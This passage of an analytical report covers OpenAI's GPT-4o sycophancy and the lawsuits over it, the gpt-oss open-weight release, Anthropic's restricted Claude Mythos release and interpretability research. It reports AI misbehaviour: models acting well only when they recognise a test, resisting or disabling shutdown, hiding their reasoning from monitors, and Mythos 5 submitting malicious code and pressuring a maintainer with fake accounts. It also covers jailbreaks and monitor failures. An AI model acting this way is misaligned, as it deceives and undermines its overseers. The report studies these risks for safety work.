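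Some of the work took longer. When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, OpenAI reported significant progress in reducing sycophancy. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) describes the company's plan that September for the next 120 days, which included sending some conversations with distressed users to a model that applied safety rules more consistently. OpenAI did not add emotional reliance, or mental health emergencies other than suicide, to its standard tests for future models until October, when it was already facing its first lawsuit over a suicide.

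### What the lawsuits claim

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, sued OpenAI on 26 August 2025 for wrongful death, product liability and negligence. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), they claimed that OpenAI had technology for blocking users who ask for copyrighted material but chose not to use it in conversations about self-harm.

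In November, lawyers filed seven more suits on behalf of six adults and a teenager, four of whom had died by suicide. According to the Japanese incident tracker 誰が何をしたか覚えていよう, the plaintiffs' main claim is that OpenAI released GPT-4o early despite internal warnings that it was too sycophantic and psychologically manipulative. The next month, the heirs of Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old woman whose son killed her and then himself, sued OpenAI and Microsoft (Fortune, 2025). They allege that ChatGPT intensified the son's paranoid delusions and directed them at her.

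These claims extend beyond the April update. Tech Justice Law, which represents many of the plaintiffs, traces the coordinated cases to GPT-4o as a whole in its *Case Update*. Adams died in August 2025, more than three months after OpenAI restored the earlier version. If the plaintiffs are right, withdrawing the update removed an extreme case of a problem the model already had.

In October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, as Florida had in June. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded safety claims, particularly to parents. They cite some models' sycophancy as evidence that OpenAI tried to make users dependent, and accuse it of rushing releases without enough testing. They also cite OpenAI's failure to provide the computing power it had promised for safety research, and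 the break-in at Hugging Face. The states thus attribute both harm to teenagers and AI agents acting against their users' intentions to the same carelessness.

A Lebanese father sued OpenAI the same week over his 15-year-old son's death in April 2026. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports his claim that ChatGPT neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services when the boy expressed suicidal thoughts. The case matters for judging OpenAI's later changes because the boy died six months after the company reported large improvements.

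### How OpenAI has responded

OpenAI called Raine's death a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT had caused it. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company told the court that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for several years before he used ChatGPT. OpenAI called the seven November cases heartbreaking and said it was reviewing the claims.

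OpenAI also argues more broadly that ChatGPT is a service rather than a product, which would protect the company from the stricter standards of product liability law. The families answer that choices such as favouring emotional intimacy over safety are defects in a product's design.

The courts have mostly dealt with procedure so far. In early 2026 a San Francisco judge brought about a dozen cases together, and by December there were 33. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that the court approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers in August. According to Law360's *Emily Lyons v. OpenAi Foundation et al* (2025), a federal judge let a separate suit by the estate of Adams's son go ahead in April because of "substantial doubt" that the state case would resolve it.

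In any single case, it will be hard to establish whether a chatbot caused the harm. The person may have been at risk for years, and the chatbot may have directed them to a helpline many times but still made things worse in other conversations.

### How many users show signs of crisis

In October 2025, OpenAI published its first estimates of how many people have such conversations. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) also compares an updated GPT-5 with the version from August and with GPT-4o:

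| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Acceptable answers in hard tests, August version → updated version | Fewer bad answers than GPT-4o, as judged by clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 27% → 92% | 39% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 77% → 91% | 52% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 50% → 97% | 42% |

With more than 800 million people using ChatGPT each week, the Australian Psychological Society calculated that 0.07% of users is 560,000 people and 0.15% is 1.2 million.

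These numbers don't measure how many people ChatGPT harmed. Many people in any group of 800 million will be in crisis for reasons unrelated to ChatGPT, and ChatGPT may have helped some of them. OpenAI also warned that such conversations are so rare that small differences in method could change the estimates considerably, and that some people are counted in more than one category.

The improvement is probably real, though the test scores may exaggerate it. OpenAI chose conversations that were likely to produce bad answers, and an automated grader marked the answers. The clinicians found a smaller improvement over a different model, and agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time. OpenAI estimated that bad answers fell by 65% to 80% in actual use. But the August version gave acceptable answers in only about a quarter of the hard conversations about psychosis and mania, three months after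 OpenAI promised to take behaviour more seriously.

### The tests in 2026

OpenAI's newer tests use a simulated user who responds to the model, so that a conversation can gradually go wrong over many messages. These tests are better suited to measuring sycophancy than tests of a single reply, because a model may handle the first worrying message well but the fortieth badly.

*GPT-5.6* (2026), OpenAI's report on a new default model, shows that the share of safe messages in self-harm conversations fell from 96.7% for the previous model to 90.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol in the deliberately difficult tests of August 2026. Unsafe messages were therefore three times as common. OpenAI released the model anyway because trials with real users had shown no increase in bad responses, and it promised to investigate why the results differed.

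This resembles the decision of April 2025, when OpenAI also trusted a user trial over a warning from another source. It later promised to block launches based on indirect evidence even when user trials looked good. The 2026 trial was better because it measured harmful responses rather than whether people liked the model. But a trial can miss a rare harm. At OpenAI's 2025 rate, a week-long trial of 100,000 people would include about 150 who show explicit signs of suicidal planning. If the share of those 150 who get a dangerous answer tripled from 1% to 3%, the number of cases would rise from one or two to four or five, which could easily be chance.

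The following month, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported significant gains in conversations where the danger becomes clear only from the wider context. With the protections for under-18s switched on, Astra also did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six categories of tests for teenagers, including self-harm and emotional reliance. OpenAI now has tests for the kind of harm it missed in 2025, but a bad result on one of them doesn't automatically stop a launch.

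### Did work on catastrophe crowd out this harm?

One explanation for the April failure is that OpenAI focused too much on catastrophic risks. Its review process gives this some support. OpenAI had formal tests for biological weapons and cyberattacks, and it admitted that its process for reviewing general behaviour was "less robust and formalized" than its process for the risks it tracked. This focus on severe harm may have led staff to think of safety mainly as stopping dangerous users.

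But unequal procedures don't prove that one kind of work took resources from the other. OpenAI already tested answers about suicide and had researchers studying emotional reliance. Its own testers had also warned it, and acting on their warning would have required delaying the release rather than adding staff. The Superalignment team had been short of computing power a year earlier, so it is hard to argue that long-term safety work was using up the company's resources.

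Commercial pressure explains the final decision better, because OpenAI gave more weight to evidence that users liked the update than to its testers' doubts. OpenAI wasn't necessarily in a hurry, since neither of its accounts mentions a deadline or a competitor. A company with plenty of time could make the same mistake if it judged a model mainly by its popularity. The states make the stronger claim that OpenAI used sycophancy to keep people engaged. If so, they need to explain why it withdrew a version that trial users had liked, though public complaints may be part of the reason.

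Internal records could show which of these explanations is right. If someone proposed a launch test for sycophancy before April 2025 and managers refused because the testing staff were needed for biology or cybersecurity, then work on catastrophic risk did crowd out work on sycophancy. If they refused because the test would delay releases, the cause was commercial pressure to release quickly. If nobody proposed a test, the failure was more of an oversight. Some of these records may become public through the lawsuits. According to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026), the judge coordinated the cases partly so that discovery, in which each side has to hand over evidence, could be handled for all of them together. Comparing companies would also help. The crowding-out explanation would look weak if developers that released models just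 as quickly but did little work on catastrophic risk had the same trouble with sycophancy.

### Sycophancy as an early form of a long-term problem

Whichever explanation is right, the failure resembles one that researchers fear in much more capable systems. Christiano, for example, had worried about a model that learns to mislead the people who rate it. OpenAI wanted a model that was good for its users, but it partly rewarded the model for their approval, and training widened the gap between what users approved of and what was good for them.

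The comparison is limited because nothing in OpenAI's accounts suggests that GPT-4o was planning to deceive anyone or hiding its behaviour. Users also noticed the flattery almost at once, whereas they might not notice it in a more capable system. So the April update is good evidence that rewarding approval can produce the wrong behaviour, but weak evidence that it produces a model that pursues approval by any means available.

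Researchers could test whether reducing sycophancy also addresses a long-term risk. They could train several copies of a model, varying how much the training rewards user approval, then give them tasks whose answers the user can't check, such as summarising a long document that only the model has read. If the copies trained more heavily on approval also hide their mistakes or invent good news, reducing sycophancy is early work on a long-term risk. If they only become more effusive, OpenAI can treat sycophancy mainly as a present harm, and reducing it would be little evidence of whether people could control a later system.

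## Release decisions on OpenAI's open-weight models and Anthropic's Claude Mythos

OpenAI could withdraw the flattering version of GPT-4o because the model ran on the company's own servers. It gave up that option for gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, which it released in August 2025 as its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Anyone can download and change these models and keep the copies for good, so OpenAI had to judge the danger correctly before release. Eight months later, Anthropic let only selected organisations use Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at breaking into software, and kept it on servers it could control. Anthropic could therefore have tightened or ended access if it had misjudged the danger.

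### What OpenAI hoped to gain from open weights

The larger gpt-oss model has 117 billion parameters. The smaller one has 21 billion and runs on a computer with 16 gigabytes of memory. Developers can retrain either model for a particular job. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the larger model did nearly as well as o3, then one of OpenAI's best models, in tests on health conversations. A clinic could run it without sending patient records to another company, and OpenAI thought this might matter most in global health, where privacy and cost are often obstacles.

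*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), points out further advantages of open-weight models: a supplier can't change or discontinue a model that customers already hold, and some safety research requires access to the weights.

OpenAI had long-term risk in mind when it chose to put no direct training pressure on the written reasoning of its gpt-oss models. It had found that a model penalised for "bad thoughts" in its reasoning can learn to hide them and still misbehave. OpenAI wanted developers to be able to monitor the reasoning, and outside researchers to be able to study how well such monitoring works.

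Open weights prevent a developer from watching for misuse, banning users or improving the safeguards later. OpenAI acknowledged that attackers could train the models to stop refusing, and that it would then have no way to revoke access. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) similarly said of a Chinese open-weight model that people who run it themselves can get around its safeguards, however well those resist clever prompts.

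Sam Altman postponed OpenAI's open-weight release in July 2025, saying on X that the company needed time for more safety tests and could not take the weights back after releasing them.

### What a malicious user could make of gpt-oss

OpenAI tested the version it planned to publish, which did not reach the High threshold in any of the three categories in its safety framework. It also built the kind of version an attacker might make, with no refusals and with extra training in biology or cybersecurity. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, assumed an attacker with technical skill and at least a million dollars to spend on computing, who could not have built such a model from nothing. They compared these worst-case versions, which OpenAI never released, with several standards:

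| Compared with | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's High threshold | Below | Below |
| OpenAI's o3 | One point better on one internal test, worse on the others | Equal or worse on every test |
| Human experts | Better on some written questions, worse at finding errors in laboratory procedures | No human comparison |
| Other open-weight models | Usually the best, mostly by small margins | No comparison |

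The extra training helped much more in biology than in cybersecurity, where the model's main weaknesses were general, such as poor time management and giving up too early. No model in the comparison, including o3, completed any of the five simulated network attacks without hints. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and agreed that even the worst-case versions did not reach High capability. OpenAI was already treating ChatGPT agent as High in biology, so it was not releasing the weights of its most capable system.

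Wallace and colleagues listed several reasons they might have underestimated an attacker. Their training data were fairly small and included no real, previously unknown security flaws, and they gave the model only simple tools. They had also filtered some dangerous biology out of the original training data, which an attacker might put back.

OpenAI asked METR, the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to review its testing method. The reviewers saw a draft and unpublished details, questioned the researchers for an hour and made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that reviewers had marked as highly urgent. For example, it added a test on correcting laboratory procedures. It declined to give the model a stronger set-up in every test, because partial trials suggested this would help little. A worst-case study should probably have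 run those tests anyway, but accepting half the recommendations was respectable, since OpenAI didn't have to accept any. The reviewers assessed how OpenAI tested the model, and the company alone decided whether to release it.

### Why an irreversible release has to be judged against later uses

A mistake does more harm when nobody can correct it. If a hypothetical model causes 10 units of harm a month and its developer notices after two months, withdrawing the model would limit the total to 20 units, but if people keep using downloaded copies for five years, the total would be 600.

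The harm per month can also grow while the weights stay the same, because people will write better software for running the model, collect better data for retraining it and pay less for computing power. If the million-dollar attack that Wallace and colleagues imagined halves in cost every year, it will cost about $31,000 after five years. A small criminal group could afford that, even if only governments and large companies would have tried the attack in 2025.

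A company releasing open weights has to consider risks over the whole medium term, even if the model is harmless at release. For gpt-oss, that includes what people could do with it in 2028. OpenAI's worst-case test partly covers this, because an attacker with a large budget today resembles an ordinary attacker a few years from now, but it can't account for methods that nobody has invented yet.

The danger can also fall over time, as programmers fix the flaws that an old model can find and attackers move on to newer models. How much it falls depends on what other companies publish in the meantime.

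### Added risk compared with models already public

Publishing a model gives attackers little if they can already download an equally capable one. OpenAI gave the comparison with existing models more weight for gpt-oss than in its earlier releases, because it could do so little after publication. It found that on most biology tests, at least one existing open-weight model scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological risk, without substantially advancing what open models could do.

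The added risk of publishing gpt-oss fell within weeks as rival models came out, although gpt-oss itself was no safer. At first OpenAI mainly compared gpt-oss with a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and SecureBio found that the worst-case version of gpt-oss generally did better than DeepSeek's model. Two more Chinese models, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, came out during testing, and OpenAI judged them competitive with the worst-case version. OpenAI had not given the rival models the same malicious training, so it probably underestimated how dangerous they could become and overestimated the risk gpt-oss would add.

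The comparison is sensible for a single release but can mislead over a series. Suppose a model becomes seriously dangerous at a score of 100, and the best public model scores 70. One company publishes a model that scores 75, a competitor follows with 80, and after six such releases a model that scores 100 is public. Every company can truthfully say that it added only five points. OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 raised the same problem on a smaller scale. Wallace and colleagues recognised this problem and recommended considering absolute as well as added risk. OpenAI applies a threshold for absolute risk to its own models, but the threshold doesn't bind other developers. The researchers also expected that even small open-weight models might reach High if progress continued at a similar pace.

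### Mythos Preview and the case for a head start

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It would have let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tools had run five million times without detecting the problem. The developers fixed both flaws before Anthropic described them.

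Anthropic decided not to offer Claude Mythos to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase, several security companies and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

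It argued that other developers would soon have similar models, and that some of them might not guard against misuse. An attacker and a defender with the same model will find many of the same flaws. Once the defender repairs a flaw, the attacker can no longer exploit it. But if both get the model on the same day, attackers can strike while defenders are still writing repairs.

Suppose the model can find 10,000 serious flaws and developers repair 1,500 a month. With a lead of seven months they can repair all of them, but with four months 4,000 remain. Customers then have to install the repairs, which takes longer still. The length of the lead therefore matters a lot, and the number of flaws found is a poor measure of success by itself. Anthropic later reported that its partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities, but it is harder to know how many of the repairs have been installed.

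A head start is less useful in biology, because nobody could protect a whole population against a new virus in a few months.

Simon Willison supported Anthropic's decision in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026). Sceptics who suspected exaggeration pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests, as Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) recounts. That weakens any claim that Anthropic's model was unique, but not the claim that it was dangerous. AISI tested the model independently and described it in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* as a step up from earlier frontier models. AISI later counted both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 among the largest jumps it had seen.

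### One model with different safeguards

Two months after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic released a version of its successor to everyone. This version, Claude Fable 5, has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5 but more safeguards. Separate AI systems called classifiers check requests to Fable 5, and if a request seems to concern hacking, biology or chemistry, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. The classifiers also check for distillation, which means training a competing model on Claude's answers.

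Anthropic reported that outsiders had spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a trick that works on almost any blocked request, and hadn't found one. AISI had made progress towards one in a short test. Anthropic thought preventing jailbreaks completely was probably impossible, and aimed to make them slow and expensive enough that staff could notice them first. It also began storing records of all use of these models for 30 days to help detect attacks. None of these measures would work for a model that people run on their own machines.

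The arrangement changed over the year:

| 2026 | Model | Who can use it | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Mythos Preview | Selected defenders | No public version |
| June | Fable 5 | Public | Opus 4.8 answers flagged requests |
| June | Mythos 5 | Project Glasswing members, with a few biologists to follow | Anthropic lifts those that block the user's field |
| November | Fable 5.2 | Public | Opus 4.8 answers flagged security questions, Opus 5 those on biology |
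| November | Mythos 5.2 | Security and life-science teams that pass verification | Adjusted to their work |

On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic restored them on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). If Anthropic had published the weights, the order could not have recalled the copies. But the withdrawal also took Mythos 5 away from the defenders it was meant to help, for almost three weeks of a lead that lasts only months. The value of being able to withdraw a model therefore depends on the government's judgement as well as the developer's.

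Under the newer arrangement, described in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, access depends more on the user than on the model. Verified security teams can use several models, including the cheaper Opus 5.5, with fewer restrictions. This makes sense because dangerous abilities soon appear in a company's other products. On one of Anthropic's hacking tests, Opus 5.5 without safeguards scored 67.6%, compared with 61.7% for Mythos 5.1, so restricting only the top model would have left much of the same ability on general sale. Anthropic evidently still considers its classifiers inadequate for future models, since in November it paused general releases of new frontier models until the classifiers improve.

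### How long the lead lasted

Z.ai, a Chinese company also known as Zhipu AI, announced GLM-5.3 in mid-August 2026, a little over four months after Mythos Preview. It gave selected security partners access first and published the weights about two weeks later.

Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks on software without human help, as Mythos Preview could. Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that the model succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. In Anthropic's simulations, simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Fasano and colleagues concluded that GLM-5.3 gives malicious users significantly more capability, but acknowledged that it can also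 help defenders.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in warning people about a free competitor, but other evidence supports its warning. CAISI also judged GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. AISI had measured the gap shortly before, using the earlier GLM-5.2 from June 2026. On short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, which AISI estimated would take an expert about 20 hours, it got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months old. In 2025, AISI had found a gap of six to ten months.

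AISI warned that its result couldn't show whether open models would also repeat the jump of April 2026. GLM-5.3 seems to have done so within about five months, though not in every ability. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports Z.ai's own comparison with the newer Mythos 5. GLM-5.3 was slightly better at finding known flaws, scoring 84.5% against 83.8%. It was much worse at turning flaws into attacks, scoring 54.4% against 78.0% on one test and completing 130 tasks against 247 on another. Defenders most need to find flaws, so by this measure GLM-5.3 helps them somewhat more than it helps attackers.

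The lead may also depend on how much competitors can copy. In Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), researchers at the security company Graphistry suggest that Z.ai may have built GLM-5.2 partly by distilling GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. Z.ai didn't respond to Axios. If the researchers are right, restricting a model can lengthen the lead, because competitors have fewer of its answers to train on. If Z.ai found its own methods, restriction affects only who can use Anthropic's model until competitors catch up.

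Five months is not much time to repair the world's software before an open-weight rival arrives, and defenders must start again with each new model because it finds flaws that its predecessor missed. The damage has not been obvious so far. Blanco cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who noted in October that nobody had publicly linked a serious attack to GLM-5.3 more than a month after its release. Lambert took this as a reason to doubt the case for banning open models. It is some evidence against an immediate wave of attacks, but victims often don't know which tools an attacker used, and a careful break-in can take months to discover. The lack of known attacks may also be partly a result of the restriction, if the head start worked.

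### Objections to restricted access

Restricted access concentrates power. Anthropic gave a tool for finding flaws in other people's software to some of the world's richest technology companies and a large bank, while their smaller competitors had to wait. Anthropic can reply that billions of people use these companies' software, so repairing it protects people without access to the model. It also included open-source groups, and in October it opened applications to qualifying security professionals in three tiers. This reply is convincing for the first few weeks, when somebody had to choose quickly, but less so for a permanent arrangement, because a private company still decides who counts as a defender. Anthropic itself suggested that an independent body might eventually be better suited to run such work.

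The safeguards also burden legitimate researchers. *Behold Mythos!* describes the limits on Fable 5 as unprecedented, and Anthropic admitted that they sometimes blocked harmless requests. It reported that the safeguards affected fewer than 5% of sessions, but an average can conceal a heavy burden on a few people. If security and biology made up 3% of sessions, Anthropic could block every one of them and still report a figure below 5%. Anthropic reduced the burden by having an older model answer blocked requests, and it later narrowed the biology filters and created verification programmes. Students and independent researchers may find it harder than large companies to pass verification. These programmes also don't help researchers who need to examine or alter a model's weights, which is a good argument for also publishing less dangerous models such as gpt-oss.

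The third complaint is that the restriction suited Anthropic. News that a model is too dangerous to release is good advertising, as critics said of GPT-2, and after the free credits Anthropic charged $125 per million tokens (short pieces of text) that Mythos Preview wrote. A company short of computing power may also prefer a few customers who pay a lot. Anthropic was short of it in June, when it planned to remove Fable 5 from its subscriptions after two weeks and restore it once it had enough capacity. But the flaws were real, AISI confirmed the model's ability, and Anthropic gave up two months of general sales of its best product. It then charged $50 for the same amount of text from Mythos 5 and $40 from Fable 5.2. Caution and commercial interest probably both favoured a restricted release, so the decision is weak evidence of which one Anthropic would choose if they conflicted.

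The two companies' approaches may conflict more now that GLM-5.3 is public. By the reasoning OpenAI applied to gpt-oss, Anthropic would add little risk if it let Fable users do anything that GLM-5.3 can already do. Security researchers and customers would welcome this, so the commercial argument here favours loosening the safeguards. But if every developer did the same, they would all end up matching the least careful one. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that researchers can already find many of the same flaws without Mythos. The safeguards therefore matter most for what only the newest models can do, such as building attacks that GLM-5.3 cannot, and Anthropic would have to keep adjusting them as open models catch up.

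## Interpretability teams' turn to nearer-term problems

The filters on Fable 5 check what users ask for, but they can't show why the model behaves as it does. Interpretability researchers try to explain this behaviour by studying the calculations inside the network. For years the teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic worked mainly towards a complete account of those calculations. Google DeepMind's team announced in December 2025 that it had moved away from this goal over the previous year, and Anthropic's team announced a similar shift a year later. Both now favour problems they can study in today's models, though they expect much of the benefit to come with later models.

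### What a complete account was for

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and changes them layer by layer until it produces the next word. Developers can see every number but usually don't know what it represents. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) quotes a 2021 passage in which Anthropic researchers compared their work to recovering readable source code from a finished program. The researchers hoped this work would explain current safety problems, reveal new ones, and perhaps even help people anticipate problems in powerful models not yet built.

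That last hope matters most for long-term risk. Suppose two models behave identically in every test, but one has learned to behave well only until it can act without supervision. More tests of the same kind won't distinguish them, but their internal calculations must differ somewhere. A partial account of those calculations might be enough to find the hidden plan, though researchers would need something much closer to a complete account to show that a model has no such plan. Amodei hoped the field would succeed before models became overwhelmingly powerful.

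One obstacle was that individual neurons, the small units that make up much of a network, seemed to serve several unrelated functions. One neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons represents unrelated concepts using the same neurons.

Researchers tried to interpret a model's activations with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that represents the activations as a combination of a few items from a very long list, then tries to rebuild the original activations from those items. Researchers hope that each item stands for one concept, so that a person can tell what the model is representing.

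### Why Google DeepMind's team changed course

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Neel Nanda and seven colleagues at Google DeepMind, explains their team's change of direction. The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, measuring how accurately they could rebuild a model's activations from a few features. The scores improved, but nobody knew what a given error meant in practice, or how small it had to be for the method to be useful.

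The team learned more from practical tasks, where the results were often weak. It had expected detectors built from sparse autoencoders to handle unfamiliar kinds of text better than ordinary ones, but they mostly didn't. The method also did poorly at removing chosen knowledge from a model. It did help researchers discover things they weren't looking for, such as a goal that colleagues had hidden in a model. The team concluded that someone who already knows what to look for should collect examples of it instead of using a sparse autoencoder, and it cut back its work on the method.

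A complete account of how a network works also still seemed far away. When researchers switch off one part of a network, other parts can compensate, so the experiment doesn't show what the first part normally does. Newer models also reason at length and use tools, which most existing techniques handle badly. But these models had become more useful to study, because they recognised when they were being tested and cheated on tasks, which earlier models rarely did.

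The team's new method starts from a distant goal and works back to something measurable:

1. Researchers choose a goal that would help AGI turn out well, such as being able to judge how well aligned a future model is.
2. They pick a narrower goal on the way to it, which they call a "North Star". Here it could be to stop models from acting differently in tests.
3. They find a stand-in, or "proxy task", on a current model. They might take a model that behaves better when it recognises a test, and try to suppress that recognition.
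4. They try the simplest methods first, such as changing the prompt or reading the model's written reasoning, and invent new ones only if those fail.

For more open-ended research, the team aims to find out within two weeks whether an idea is working. Researchers must then make a deliberate decision to continue.

### Evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

The team's main example came from Anthropic. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and chose the most ethical action in order to pass.

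A small group led by Jack Lindsey at Anthropic compared the model's activations on two contrasting prompts to find a steering vector, in this case a direction in the activations associated with being tested. When they subtracted this vector while the model was working, misaligned behaviour that the original result had hidden appeared in roughly 8% of cases. Sparse autoencoders, despite the effort that had gone into them, did not beat a vector made from one pair of prompts.

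Google DeepMind points out a possible flaw in the 8% figure. The vector might contain something related to bad behaviour as well as to tests, in which case subtracting it could cause failures that wouldn't otherwise happen. The team doesn't think this happened with Sonnet 4.5, but researchers have to rule out this kind of problem.

The example supports using simple methods more than it supports choosing a stand-in task at the start. Lindsey's group began by wondering what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. Lindsey told the Google DeepMind team that measurable tasks are useful as a final check but not particularly helpful along the way. Another project Lindsey supervised, on the "assistant" character that chatbots adopt, went on for a month or two without a clear goal before producing any findings. A strict two-week limit might have ended it early.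 The Google DeepMind team responds that Lindsey's group has unusually good judgement and early access to new models, where there is more to discover by chance.

### What changed at Anthropic

Lindsey (2026) later announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's whole interpretability team now concentrates on work likely to affect AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

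One reason is that models' written reasoning may reveal less than it used to, so people may need another way to see what a model is planning. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. OpenAI reported that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol, the problem Korbak was investigating before his dismissal. In the same week as Lindsey's announcement, AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) repeated the institute's warning that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could get worse as AI develops.

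The team also spends more time investigating real incidents, including attacks by AI systems on real people and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. During a July 2026 test by AISI, for example, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer. According to Lindsey, such investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or what in its situation drove the decision. Interpretability is a natural way to study both.

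*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one of Anthropic's newer tools, which translates a model's activations into ordinary language. The tool uses two copies of the model under study. The first turns an activation into a written description, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Both are trained to make the reconstruction accurate, so the description has to carry information about the original activation. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used the tool to find cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so.

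This training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true, so the first copy might describe something the activation doesn't contain. A safety team could then spend days investigating a plot that doesn't exist, or trust a harmless description of a real one. Anthropic already bases some of its production monitors on tools that turn activations into text, but Lindsey says they are not reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

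Anthropic's interpretability team has kept some of its older programme and still does basic research on how models think and how they generalise from training, now alongside applied work. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, August 2026) examines which connections in a single-layer model are useful and which are irrelevant or harmful. Anyone hoping to read a network like a program has to answer that question.

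### What faster feedback is worth

A team that gets an answer every two weeks can try about 25 ideas a year, while one that waits six months can try two. If one idea in 20 works, the first team has about a 72% chance of finding at least one that works in a year, and the second about 10%. Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind were in a position similar to the second team's. After an influential 2023 paper on sparse autoencoders, they worked for six months without learning much about whether the method could do what they hoped.

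Short AGI forecasts strengthen the case for working on nearer-term problems, since slow research may finish too late. The Google DeepMind team wants its work to be useful within about ten years. It thinks AGI could plausibly arrive in two to five years, so it particularly values work that would help by then. But it would still want frequent feedback if AGI were 20 years away, because it thinks long-term progress usually consists of shorter steps.

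Simple methods can also settle a question quickly. In one study, researchers gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a series of mathematics problems and warned it that the machine would shut down before it finished. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown script, which looked like an early case of an AI system resisting human control. The researchers could explain this without looking inside the network, because the model's written reasoning showed that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they made clear that the shutdown took priority, it always complied.

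### When the stand-in stops resembling the goal

The arithmetic about 25 ideas holds only if a good result after two weeks indicates progress on the real problem. Google DeepMind warns that it may not, and gives the example of a lie detector that catches a model only when the model writes something like "I should lie now".

Suppose a detector catches only the lies that a model admits in its reasoning. If researchers test it on 100 lies, 90 of which the model admits, it catches 90%. If a later model admits only 10 of its 100 lies, the detector catches 10% of them, but researchers who keep using the old test will still measure 90%.

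The team's remedy is to keep looking for ways the proxy could differ from the goal, and to replace it when it does. This should work for many problems, but it is harder with a model that deceives people well, because researchers can't tell that the detector has missed a lie unless they already know the statement is a lie.

The shutdown study has a similar weakness. It succeeded because Gemini's reasoning was readable. A year later, Anthropic cited the possible loss of readable reasoning as a reason for its own change. Follow-up work by Palisade, another research group, found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even after the clarified instruction. The Google DeepMind team couldn't investigate this properly because it had no access to those models' internals.

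Using an interpretability tool in training can also make the tool less reliable. OpenAI put no direct training pressure on the reasoning of gpt-oss because the models might have learned to hide things. A model could similarly learn to evade tools that read its activations if they were used in its training.

### Gao's defence of the ambitious programme

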